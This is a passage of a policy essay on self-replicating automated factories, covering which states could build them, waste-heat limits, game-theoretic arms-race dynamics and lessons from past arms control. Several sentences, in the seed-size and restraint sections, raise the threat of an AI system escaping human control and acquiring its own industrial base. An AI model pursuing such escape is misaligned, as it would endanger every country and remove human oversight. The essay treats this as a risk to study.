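The comparison is good evidence that the American result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry, but it is not evidence that each of the 18 countries could build a self-replicating system alone. In Binder's results, Greece has a slightly higher maximum growth rate than Japan (0.51 against 0.50) and a much higher one than Germany, even though Japan and Germany make most kinds of industrial machinery and Greece imports a great deal of it.

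The calculation leaves out trade and the differences between products within an industry. If a country's electronics firms make only thermostats, then in the model, expanding them would still yield processors. The growth rate measures how much capital a country needs for each unit of output, so it is a poor guide to whether the country can make all the necessary products.

Binder left China, the country with the most robots, out of the comparison because he could not find reliable data for it. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to capital.

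### Why one seed is enough

A country that imports ordinary machines has to keep buying them to get more, but a fully closed system needs only one delivery, after which the buyer can build more systems and even sell them to others. The system grows at the same rate whether the first seed was bought, built or stolen.

A small seed, like a small initial investment, costs less time than one might expect. If one country's seed is *R* times smaller than another's, and both double every *T* years, the smaller system reaches any given size later by

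delay = T × log₂(R)

The table gives the delay in years.

| How much smaller the seed is | Doublings behind | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 33.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 49.8 |

As long as both systems grow at the same rate, the smaller one stays a hundred times smaller. Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. A country with a hundredth of its rival's industry would probably lose a long war of production against it. But absolute size matters if the danger is that a state could build ten thousand missiles, or that an AI system could gain its own industrial base. In those cases, starting with a small seed only delays the problem by a few years.

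An advanced country would also lose very little by giving a seed away. A country that gave away 1% of its system would fall behind by 0.0145 doublings, or about five days if the system doubled every year. The recipient would start only 6.6 doublings behind.

Closure sets a lower limit on the size of a seed. The buildings and equipment of American firms, together with the public infrastructure they rely on, are worth about $34 trillion. A seed a thousand times smaller would cost $34 billion, which many governments could afford. But one leading chip factory could take up most of that sum, so the seed would almost certainly have to import its chips. A $340 billion seed might include a chip industry, but few governments could pay for it. If chips remain indispensable and hard to make, most countries will be unable to afford a seed that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

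### One or two states, a dozen, or most

Today perhaps one to three blocs could approach closure within several years, if they had the AI. Among single countries, China comes closest, since it makes nearly everything except the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. The United States is strong in AI and chip design but depends on others for robots, gears and magnets. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe could supply most of what it lacks, although the group would have to replace Chinese magnets and batteries. Japan and Europe might form a third bloc without the United States, but only if they could match American AI and chip design. These estimates are judgements based on breadth of industry, since no one has measured the closure of a whole bloc.

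Probably only one or two countries could build self-replicating factories if advanced chips remained essential and the leading countries kept both the chips and the best AI for themselves. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest. But it also describes a policy of seeking dominance through technology exports. If those exports came to include capable AI and robots, they would help more countries build such factories.

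One country might also pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered much. Forethought considers this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which it describes as speculative and tentative. The paper examines a case where growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Other countries could still keep up by trading and copying technology. Forethought argues that to outgrow them all, a country would need more than half of world output, because with that share it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead. It thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark through its lead in AI. A lead of a few months would probably not be enough if the industrial build-out took many years, since other countries would have comparable AI long before it ended.

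About a dozen states could build such a system if strong AI were available to everyone and chips remained on sale, but assembling it still required an established manufacturing industry. They would likely include Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and India, along with the two leaders. These countries already have engineers, power grids and machine builders, and most could pay for a large seed. Any of them could lose the capability if a chip supplier cut it off before it had an alternative.

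Most states could build such a system only if the seed were nearly self-contained and simple enough to work with older chips, and if somebody sold it or published the designs along with the AI. History gives some reason to doubt that most states would gain this ability quickly. Output per person in Britain was about five times that of Mali in 1800 and is now about 25 times as high, even though much of the technology has been on sale for generations. Self-replicating factories would remove one obstacle, because they would not depend on local skilled workers. They would still need a working port and a government that could keep them secure.

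The number of capable states would probably rise over time. A need for EUV machines would keep it low for years, while open AI models and cheap robots would push it up. The number could rise suddenly if engineers found a way to do without the last scarce component, because its suppliers would then lose their control over every system at once. On present evidence, one to three blocs could most plausibly build such a system at the start, and about a dozen states could within the following decade. That estimate depends more on chips than on anything else in the table.

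## Why a country would find it hard to hold back

Every state that could build a self-replicating factory system would be safer in some ways if nobody built one, but each would also have strong reasons to build its own.

### The common interest in restraint

Waste heat is the simplest shared danger, because it would do harm even if every factory worked as intended and every government was peaceful. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 19 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled six times, it would reach about 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

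To get rid of 1% more heat, the planet has to radiate 1% more into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1%. The Earth radiates like an object at 255 degrees above absolute zero, so this is a rise of about 0.6 °C. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, would probably bring the warming at the surface closer to 2 °C.

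Energy use could grow quickly. In Binder's model of the United States, electricity generation doubles about four years after full automation and again two years later. If the whole world's energy use followed the same schedule and then doubled every year, its sixth doubling would be complete about ten years after full automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the Earth would warm by around 25 °C if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on it. At one doubling a year, the world would reach that level about six years after the sixth doubling.

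How much energy use warms the planet depends heavily on the source. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add little heat on dark ocean, though more on pale desert. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher influential on this subject, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the Earth's "heat envelope", which would leave room for about ten doublings of energy use. If nuclear power supplied that energy, it would warm the planet by nearly 10 °C before any feedbacks, so there is room for ten doublings only if most of the energy comes from well-placed solar panels.

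No country could solve this problem alone. If fifty countries of equal size shared the damage from warming equally, a country that doubled its energy use would keep all the extra output but bear only a fiftieth of the extra damage. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman suggests that states might receive heat quotas based on population, past output or some mix of the two. States would disagree about which to use, since the United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people but roughly a quarter of its output. A government that expected quotas based on output would also have a reason to grow as much as it could before the quotas were negotiated.

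Arms production creates a similar problem. If two rivals each build a thousand times as many missiles, neither gains on the other, and both risk a far worse war. An AI system that escaped human control and had its own factories would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Shulman points out that no state wants this, which gives them all a reason to insist on safe designs once they understand the danger. He thinks fear of rivals is the main obstacle. He already sees signs of this fear in American export controls on AI chips and in American and Chinese subsidies for domestic chip industries.

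### Binder's argument against lasting restraint

Binder argues that if one US state keeps the robots out through regulation, firms will build in the state next door, which gains the wealth instead. If the whole country gives up the technology and China does not, China soon has a far larger industrial base. If both give it up, they still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation would last, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes", because a government that let the robots in could soon make its country far wealthier than its neighbours.

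US states compete for money, and Congress could end that contest with one law for all fifty. The United States and China compete for military power as well as money, and no government has authority over both. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that US states do not race each other to build weapons, because a single government has a monopoly on military development. He thinks global unification may therefore be the best hope of avoiding an AI arms race, though he warns against relying on it.

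For the rest of the world, Binder's argument depends mostly on the number of governments. There are nearly 200, and only one has to want the money. But that government would also need a seed, capable AI and a supply of chips, which only a few countries could provide at first. The argument is therefore weak at the start and gets stronger as the means to build spread. The wealth might also take a while to arrive, since Binder himself expects total economic output to take several years to double for the first time.

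His point about lasting temptation is harder to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that restraint has a 2% chance of breaking down each year. It would then have a 67% chance of lasting twenty years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. An agreement that only has to give safety researchers more time is much more likely to succeed than one that has to last forever.

### Havens for builders

Shulman describes how one permissive country could change the policies of others. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering investors favourable conditions. If the United States refused to allow the construction that would bring incomes of a million dollars per person, the Emirates could allow it and raise their own income a hundredfold. People elsewhere would see the result and press their governments to loosen the rules. Forethought likewise expects that growth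 involving the whole industrial base might favour China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industry with permissive regulation.

Shulman thinks civilian nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which many countries have restricted, are poor guides to whether countries would hold back automated industry, though people who expect regulation to win often cite them. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors but could not supply the whole world with it, so a few permissive countries could not capture most of the benefits. Countries that went without reactors paid somewhat more for electricity, and none of them became militarily helpless. An automated industry, however, could start in one permissive country and spread to its trading partners and then to the oceans. Holding it back would also require all the great powers to agree, whereas any country can ban nuclear power on its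 own.

He accepts that the great powers might agree to hold back, and says in the 80,000 Hours interview that he would be happy to argue about whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown is 10% or 90%. He thinks growth could slow significantly if they found a way to limit their fear of a sudden military disadvantage. He doubts they would restrict it drastically, partly because voters would want the cures that further growth could bring.

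MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that restraint would fail if only a few countries abandoned it. The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shulman has advised the funder that employs Binder, and all of them reason from incentives without measuring how often governments act on incentives this large.

### What a lead is worth

How much a government has to fear from a rival depends on how fast the rival's lead grows. If the first doubling of output takes four years, a two-year lead during that time puts the leader about 40% ahead on average, which gives the follower some time to respond. The gap widens as both economies speed up, and once output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

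Countries that have both built automated industries would still compete over how much to save. Suppose that two equal economies could each grow at up to 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. One does so. The other reinvests half, gives the rest to its people and grows at 0.4. After *t* years the ratio of their outputs is

e^(0.8t) / e^(0.4t) = e^(0.4t)

The first economy produces 2.2 times as much as the second after two years and more than seven times as much after five. In the first two years, the people of the more generous country would receive goods and services worth about one and a half times its starting annual output. That is a great deal, but their government might judge it too dangerous to give them so much. As long as the rivalry lasted, governments could therefore keep postponing the benefits that made the technology attractive.

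The pressure not to hold back depends on fast growth. If the maximum growth rate were 0.08 per year instead of 0.8, reinvesting everything would put a country only 8% ahead after two years, so its rival would risk little by holding back.

A country may still be able to deter a rival with several times its industry if its own nuclear weapons can survive an attack. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state with truly effective missile defences could strike first without fear of retaliation, and that other states might attack before such defences were ready. A much larger industry would make these defences easier to build.

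### When two rivals could hold back

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when restraint can last. In one example, two rivals each decide whether to build. A country gains 2 points if only it builds and loses 6 if only its rival does. If both build, neither gets ahead, and each loses 1 point because of the arms race.

Now add the risk of losing control of the AI, which would cost every country 100 points. If each country that builds adds a 1% risk, each builder costs both countries 1 point on average. The table gives one country's total score at three levels of risk. (The numbers are illustrations, and the calculation simply adds the two builders' risks.)

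| What the two countries do | 1% risk per builder | 3% risk per builder | 6% risk per builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This country builds alone | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Only the rival builds | −7 | −9 | −12 |
| Both build | −3 | −7 | −13 |

At a risk of 1%, the country does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −3 instead of −7 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get −3, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own.

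At 3%, the country should hold back if its rival does (0 against −1) but build if its rival builds (−7 against −9). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Restraint can now last, because neither side gains by breaking it first. But it requires trust, since the country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

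At 6%, the country should hold back even if its rival builds, because a second builder would add more danger than safety. Fear of losing control can therefore make an otherwise unworkable agreement work, or make an agreement unnecessary.

That requires governments to feel that fear and draw the right conclusion from it. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Someone who believes that a rival's AI would be much more dangerous than their own can take the risk seriously and still want to build it first.

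Governments will also disagree about the size of the risk, and the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. Suppose the true risk is 3% and ten governments' estimates scatter around it with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten will be about 0.7% on average, and in this game a government that believes the risk is 0.7% will build regardless of what the others do. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives governments a reason to share their evidence about AI risk, even with rivals.

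Racing may itself increase the risk. Tomasik notes that competitors tend to skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that rival teams would not share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they also would not share what they learn about making it more capable, which would slow them all down, so the net effect of secrecy is unclear.

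Rivals who deal with each other for many years can sometimes keep a bargain even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats. Compounding growth weakens this threat. If output doubles every year and a cheater starts one year early, the cheater's output stays twice its rival's even after the rival starts growing at the same rate.

The best argument for cooperation is the size of the possible gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that states should care more about making the transition safely than about their share of the result. Suppose a country would get 30% of a vastly larger world economy if it cooperated, 60% if it raced and won, and nothing if it raced and lost. Racing is the better choice only if the country's chance of winning is above one half, or higher still if the second 30% is worth less to it than the first. But a country that cooperates has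 to trust that it will receive its 30%. Shulman therefore urges countries to seek assurances early, while they still have something to bargain with. The Netherlands, for example, can ask for a share of the benefits while American AI companies still depend on Dutch lithography machines.

### What changes with more countries

Restraint gets harder as more states become able to build these factories. If each state has a 95% chance of holding back and decides independently, the chance that all *n* states hold back is 0.95^*n*.

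| Capable states | Probability that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 12 | 54% |
| 30 | 21% |

For thirty states to have a 90% chance of all holding back, each would need about a 99.65% chance of doing so. Even two states, each with a 95% chance of holding back in any given year, have only a 36% chance of both holding back for ten years.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for large numbers of states, because governments do not decide independently. Many would hold back only if others did, allies often follow a common policy, and a great power can press weaker states to comply. If thirty states belonged to five alliances that each decided as one, the probability that all thirty would hold back would be 77% instead of 21%.

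Pressure from the great powers could have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they agree on restraint and press everyone else to accept it. Each of the thirty states holds back with a probability of 99% if they agree and 59% if they don't. Each state's average probability of holding back is still 95%, but the probability that all thirty do so is now 67%. In this example, whether the great powers agree matters far more than whether there are ten capable states or thirty.

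The same links can make restraint collapse. Suppose ten states are in the stag hunt above, and one builder anywhere would do as much harm as the rival in the table. Each state thinks each of the others is 95% likely to hold back. The probability that all nine will do so is only 63%, below the two-thirds each state needs. All ten then have a reason to build, though none of them wanted to go first. With eight states the figure would be 70%, and restraint could last.

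However, one builder would not always do so much harm. If a small state built a system and other countries could contain it, they might continue to hold back.

### Brakes at home

Governments want wealth and security, but they also have to deal with citizens who would lose from automated factories. Machines would take the jobs of drivers, builders and factory workers, and people would have to live next to the new mines and power plants. Local opposition can be very effective. Shulman himself mentions New York and San Francisco, where legal limits on building have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction. Residents there have put up with large economic losses rather than accept new buildings.

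He replies that automated industry would bring much larger gains than new flats. Governments could also redistribute the gains. Some already spend about half of national output, and if output rose a hundredfold, the same level of redistribution would make most people far richer, even without wages. But the gains would come late. The first doubling might take four years or more, and in that time the prices of physical goods would probably rise while workers worried about their jobs. Most democracies would hold at least one national election before voters saw much benefit, which would give opponents a real chance to stop the build-out.

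Rulers might have their own reasons to hesitate. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how insiders or foreign hackers could take control of an automated army, and how a company at the technological frontier could build its own armed force. A leader who is secure today has a lot to lose from such changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that established interests might oppose AI-driven growth in some countries.

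Many people might be satisfied with slower growth, because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. On the assumption used earlier for saving, with η at 1.5, going from ten times present consumption to a hundred times adds only about a third as much wellbeing as the first tenfold rise. A slower and safer route to that second rise could look attractive. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people who had just become much richer would have more to lose and might agree to slow down. Shulman thought it reasonable to prefer doubling every year to doubling every month, but only if rivals slowed down too. People satisfied with slower growth may still fear that a faster-growing neighbour will build far more weapons than they have.

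Domestic opposition might also become less effective if, as Binder worries, governments come to need neither taxpayers nor soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people and often do, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. Even a dictator today relies on supporters who could abandon him, but robot soldiers might obey every order.

This argument applies mainly to the later stages. When a government is deciding whether to build the first self-replicating factories, it still depends on people to work and pay taxes, so they could block the factories or confine them to a special zone. Once the zone produced most of the country's output, the government would need people much less, and the limits they had won might not last.

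Oil wealth has not had the same effect everywhere, though. Shulman contrasts Norway and Alaska, which distribute their oil revenue fairly widely, with countries where a small elite steals it. He adds that a country could design its robot police to answer to parliament as well as to the president. Automation would therefore probably weaken citizens most in countries where they already have little power. Those countries might also build the factories first, because their governments would face the least resistance. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the least scrupulous states would grow faster, and that more careful states would lower their standards to keep up.

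## What earlier efforts to restrain widely available technologies show

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. That is probably fewer than incentives alone would have produced, since any country could expect the bomb to protect it from its enemies. But restraint has also failed badly. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest known programme for making them.

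### Why some limits hold

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a limit on a weapon has to be both desirable and feasible. Governments want a limit when a weapon's cruelty, indiscriminate effects or tendency to destabilise seem to outweigh its military value. Most governments have given up poison gas. The nuclear powers have kept their bombs, although these are far more horrible than gas, because they are much more useful. Arms control therefore succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

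Whether restraint is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can keep it, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them must agree. Even a state that wants to keep a rule may break it by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. Fear of such retaliation seems to matter much more than whether an agreement is legally binding.

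Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examine two other factors. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely other countries have to inspect. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon will see many unrelated secrets.

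They applied this to 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and split some by period, which gave 29 cases. The table counts the cases in which states reached any agreement, however narrow.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Military use hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The only agreement in the bottom right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is the ban on biological weapons, and it has no inspections. Three of the sixteen agreements above it were terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only 29 cases, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves rated the technologies.

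A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same rockets from the same kind of pad. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets stood on well-known open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

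Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem of inspection into a mathematical model. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, G is what the new weapons would gain, and k is what the effort costs. S is the reward that the other party can offer for compliance and withdraw after cheating. Others discover the cheating if it succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious. If it has not yet succeeded, they discover it with probability τ. So the left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

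The faster a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10, S is 4 and k is 0.4. If the state's effort to arm has a 20% chance of success in each period, the others need at least a 25% chance of catching it early. If the chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, they need at least a 50% chance.

There is also a limit on how closely states can inspect each other. Inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find the inspected state's weak points, and if they find enough, the inspecting state may prefer to attack. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating takes more inspection than a state can safely allow. Without that danger, some level of inspection would always be enough to support a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

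Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

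Better inspection methods can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both came to reject "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile plants. They eventually agreed to give each other access to one production plant, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

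### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, while weapon designers usually want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the rough amount for a first bomb. A country would have to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to get that much, which would take several thousand centrifuges of an early design about a year.

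Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A plant big enough to supply one large reactor could instead make material for about twenty bombs a year, and nobody could tell the difference from outside. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore relies on inspectors who go into the plants and account for the material.

States accept such inspectors partly because nuclear plants are few and stand apart from the rest of industry. When West Germany considered the treaty in 1967, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal German nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider threat to German security, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Coe and Vaynman write that making nuclear material is much easier to monitor than turning it into a bomb, which is a small, quick job that looks like testing ordinary explosives.

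The scarcity of fissile material only partly explains why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. The United States also protected many of the countries that could most easily have built them, and both superpowers pressed others to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea joined and then left, and all four found ways to get the material. Scarcity made a bomb slow and expensive enough to build that other governments could notice and apply pressure, but it did not make building one impossible.

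Pessimists have often underestimated what such pressure can do. According to the Stanford University News Service, Janne Nolan of the Brookings Institution warned in 1992 that states could no longer deny weapons technology to one another. Only North Korea has become a nuclear power since then, though India and Pakistan, which already had the means, have tested bombs openly. Nolan's warning fits drones better, because building them doesn't require a material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium, and no treaty has limited modern drones.

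### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet programme that broke it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian work such as making vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian government admitted its existence in 1992.

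Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks the ban on biological weapons has still probably reduced their effect on world affairs. He points out that hardly any state now claims to have them and that scientists cannot admit to working on them, though he accepts that nobody can know what states would have built without the ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it under international supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

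That success covers only the stocks that countries declared. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. A government with a small undeclared stock can still kill many people, although it would struggle to rebuild an arsenal for a major war.

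Vaynman and Volpe give modern biological and chemical weapons the same ratings. Outsiders find it hard to tell a weapons plant from a civilian one, few military units use the weapons, and civilian industry uses the underlying technology everywhere. Yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the group where inspection can work. The ratings therefore cannot explain why only one of the bans has inspectors. Trager's simpler explanation is that governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield and so had more reason to check compliance. He also thinks both bans were easier to reach because some powerful countries had better weapons available.

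Detecting a violation is also useless if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States publicly raised the anthrax outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but stayed in the convention, and the Soviet programme continued for another decade. However, leaving would hardly have stopped the programme.

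### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

Companies in many countries once made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these gases. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990.

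CFCs show that a technology can be restrained even when it is part of everyday life all over the world. The availability of substitutes helped a great deal. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, and some of the largest CFC makers expected to profit from selling the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading the controlled gases with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had about ten extra years to comply and received money from a common fund.

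Some cheating still occurred, and atmospheric measurements revealed it. In May 2018, scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before, although countries had reported almost no new production since 2010. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

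In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace about 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and global emissions dropped back the same year. Because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, researchers could establish that somebody was cheating without inspecting Chinese factories. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means that the chance of detection was high and the loss of security from monitoring was close to zero.

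### The earlier argument about molecular manufacturing

People had much the same debate forty years ago about microscopic self-replicating machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "replicating assemblers" that would build products molecule by molecule and could also build more assemblers. One danger he warned of was grey goo, replicators that escape and destroy the biosphere within days.

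He also warned that the first state to combine assemblers with automated engineering could build a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. He considered a worldwide ban but doubted that governments could verify it, and he feared that a partial ban would give the lead to whoever ignored it. He preferred that cautious democracies stay ahead and prepare defences. Binder's argument that someone would always choose to go ahead is very similar, though it does not depend on any new physics.

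In 1997, the physicist Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that such machines might make war more likely. He wrote that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that rivals with self-replicating production would each feel pressure to start a military build-up before the other did. Once both had large forces close together at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage. The conference abstract, published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, makes the same claim about "any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence". Gubrud saw no lasting solution except an integrated system of international security, in effect a single system for the whole world.

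*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, argued that countries able to make everything for themselves would have less need to trade and therefore less reason to stay on good terms.

The controls proposed at the time were mostly meant to keep replicators from escaping. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes several. In 2000, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on hardware replicators that could forage for themselves. He would have allowed safer designs such as the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators cannot continue without instructions sent from outside. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

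Such a ban would have left people nearly all the benefits of molecular manufacturing while ruling out the replicators they feared. To consume the biosphere, a machine would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies of itself. A desktop "nanofactory" would need only the ability to build copies, and it would stop when someone unplugged it.

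The arms race was a harder problem, because the safe version of the technology could also make weapons. Drexler and Phoenix accepted that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more money, and they left the matter to arms control. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) asked which military uses governments might limit before their armed forces came to depend on them.

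Freitas and Merkle opposed a ban on the whole field because they expected it to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany, because a British law of 1875 banned private experiments with explosives and rockets. The example is weak because the missiles came almost 70 years later from a state military programme, and Germany lost the war.

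Nobody has built a replicating assembler, and governments never agreed on a treaty about them, so this case does not show whether a ban would have held. Drexler writes that molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade because the public had misread his book. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, observed that the new class of weapons people had predicted "remains to be realized".

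The episode is still a reason to be careful about predicting dates, since intelligent people worried about an arms race that did not happen. It also shows that governments can neglect a supposedly decisive technology for a long time if most experts doubt that it will work. Such doubts are less likely to delay automated factories, because the factories would use industrial processes that already work and would earn money long before they were complete.

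### How automated factories compare

Lamberth and Scharre write that banning all military AI would be like 19th-century governments declaring "No industrialization". A ban on automated factories would almost literally be a ban on industrialization. The table compares automated factories with the four earlier cases.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Automated factories |
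|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a country gives up | A powerful deterrent | Little | Little | Little, given substitutes | Enormous wealth and military power |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | Only with inspections | Rarely | Only with inspections | Yes, from the air | Size yes, purpose often no |
| What inspectors might expose | Nuclear industry | Biotechnology industry | Chemical industry | Almost nothing | Much of the economy |
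| Scarce input | Fissile material | None | No single one | None | Advanced chips, perhaps temporarily |
| Result | Nine nuclear states | Huge secret violation | Declared stocks gone, some later use | About 98% phased out | No attempt so far |

Efforts to restrain nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent, but they depend on the scarcity of fissile material, which every nuclear bomb needs. Among the inputs to automated factories, only advanced chips come close to being as scarce, and engineers might well design robots that work with older chips. Chips also go into phones, cars and hospital equipment, so governments could not confine them to a few guarded sites.

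Countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons could still have nuclear electricity, which made the agreement more attractive. It is much harder to give a country the civilian benefits of automated factories without the military ones. A promise of finished goods from abroad might satisfy its consumers, but its generals would worry that other countries owned factories that could also make weapons.

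The bans on biological and chemical weapons required governments to give up weapons that most of them hardly wanted. CFCs were similar because substitutes were available. The only substitute for an automated factory is an ordinary one with human workers, which is a poor replacement if a rival factory can double its output every year. Trade penalties would also become less effective as a country approached full closure and needed fewer imports.

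Vaynman and Volpe left industrial manufacturing out of their 29 cases because it is not a weapon in itself. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would have counted as widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian uses, and that no international agreement limits them. They also think governments had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the lack of agreements may reflect how little reason governments had to try, and may not show that automated factories would be hard to restrain.

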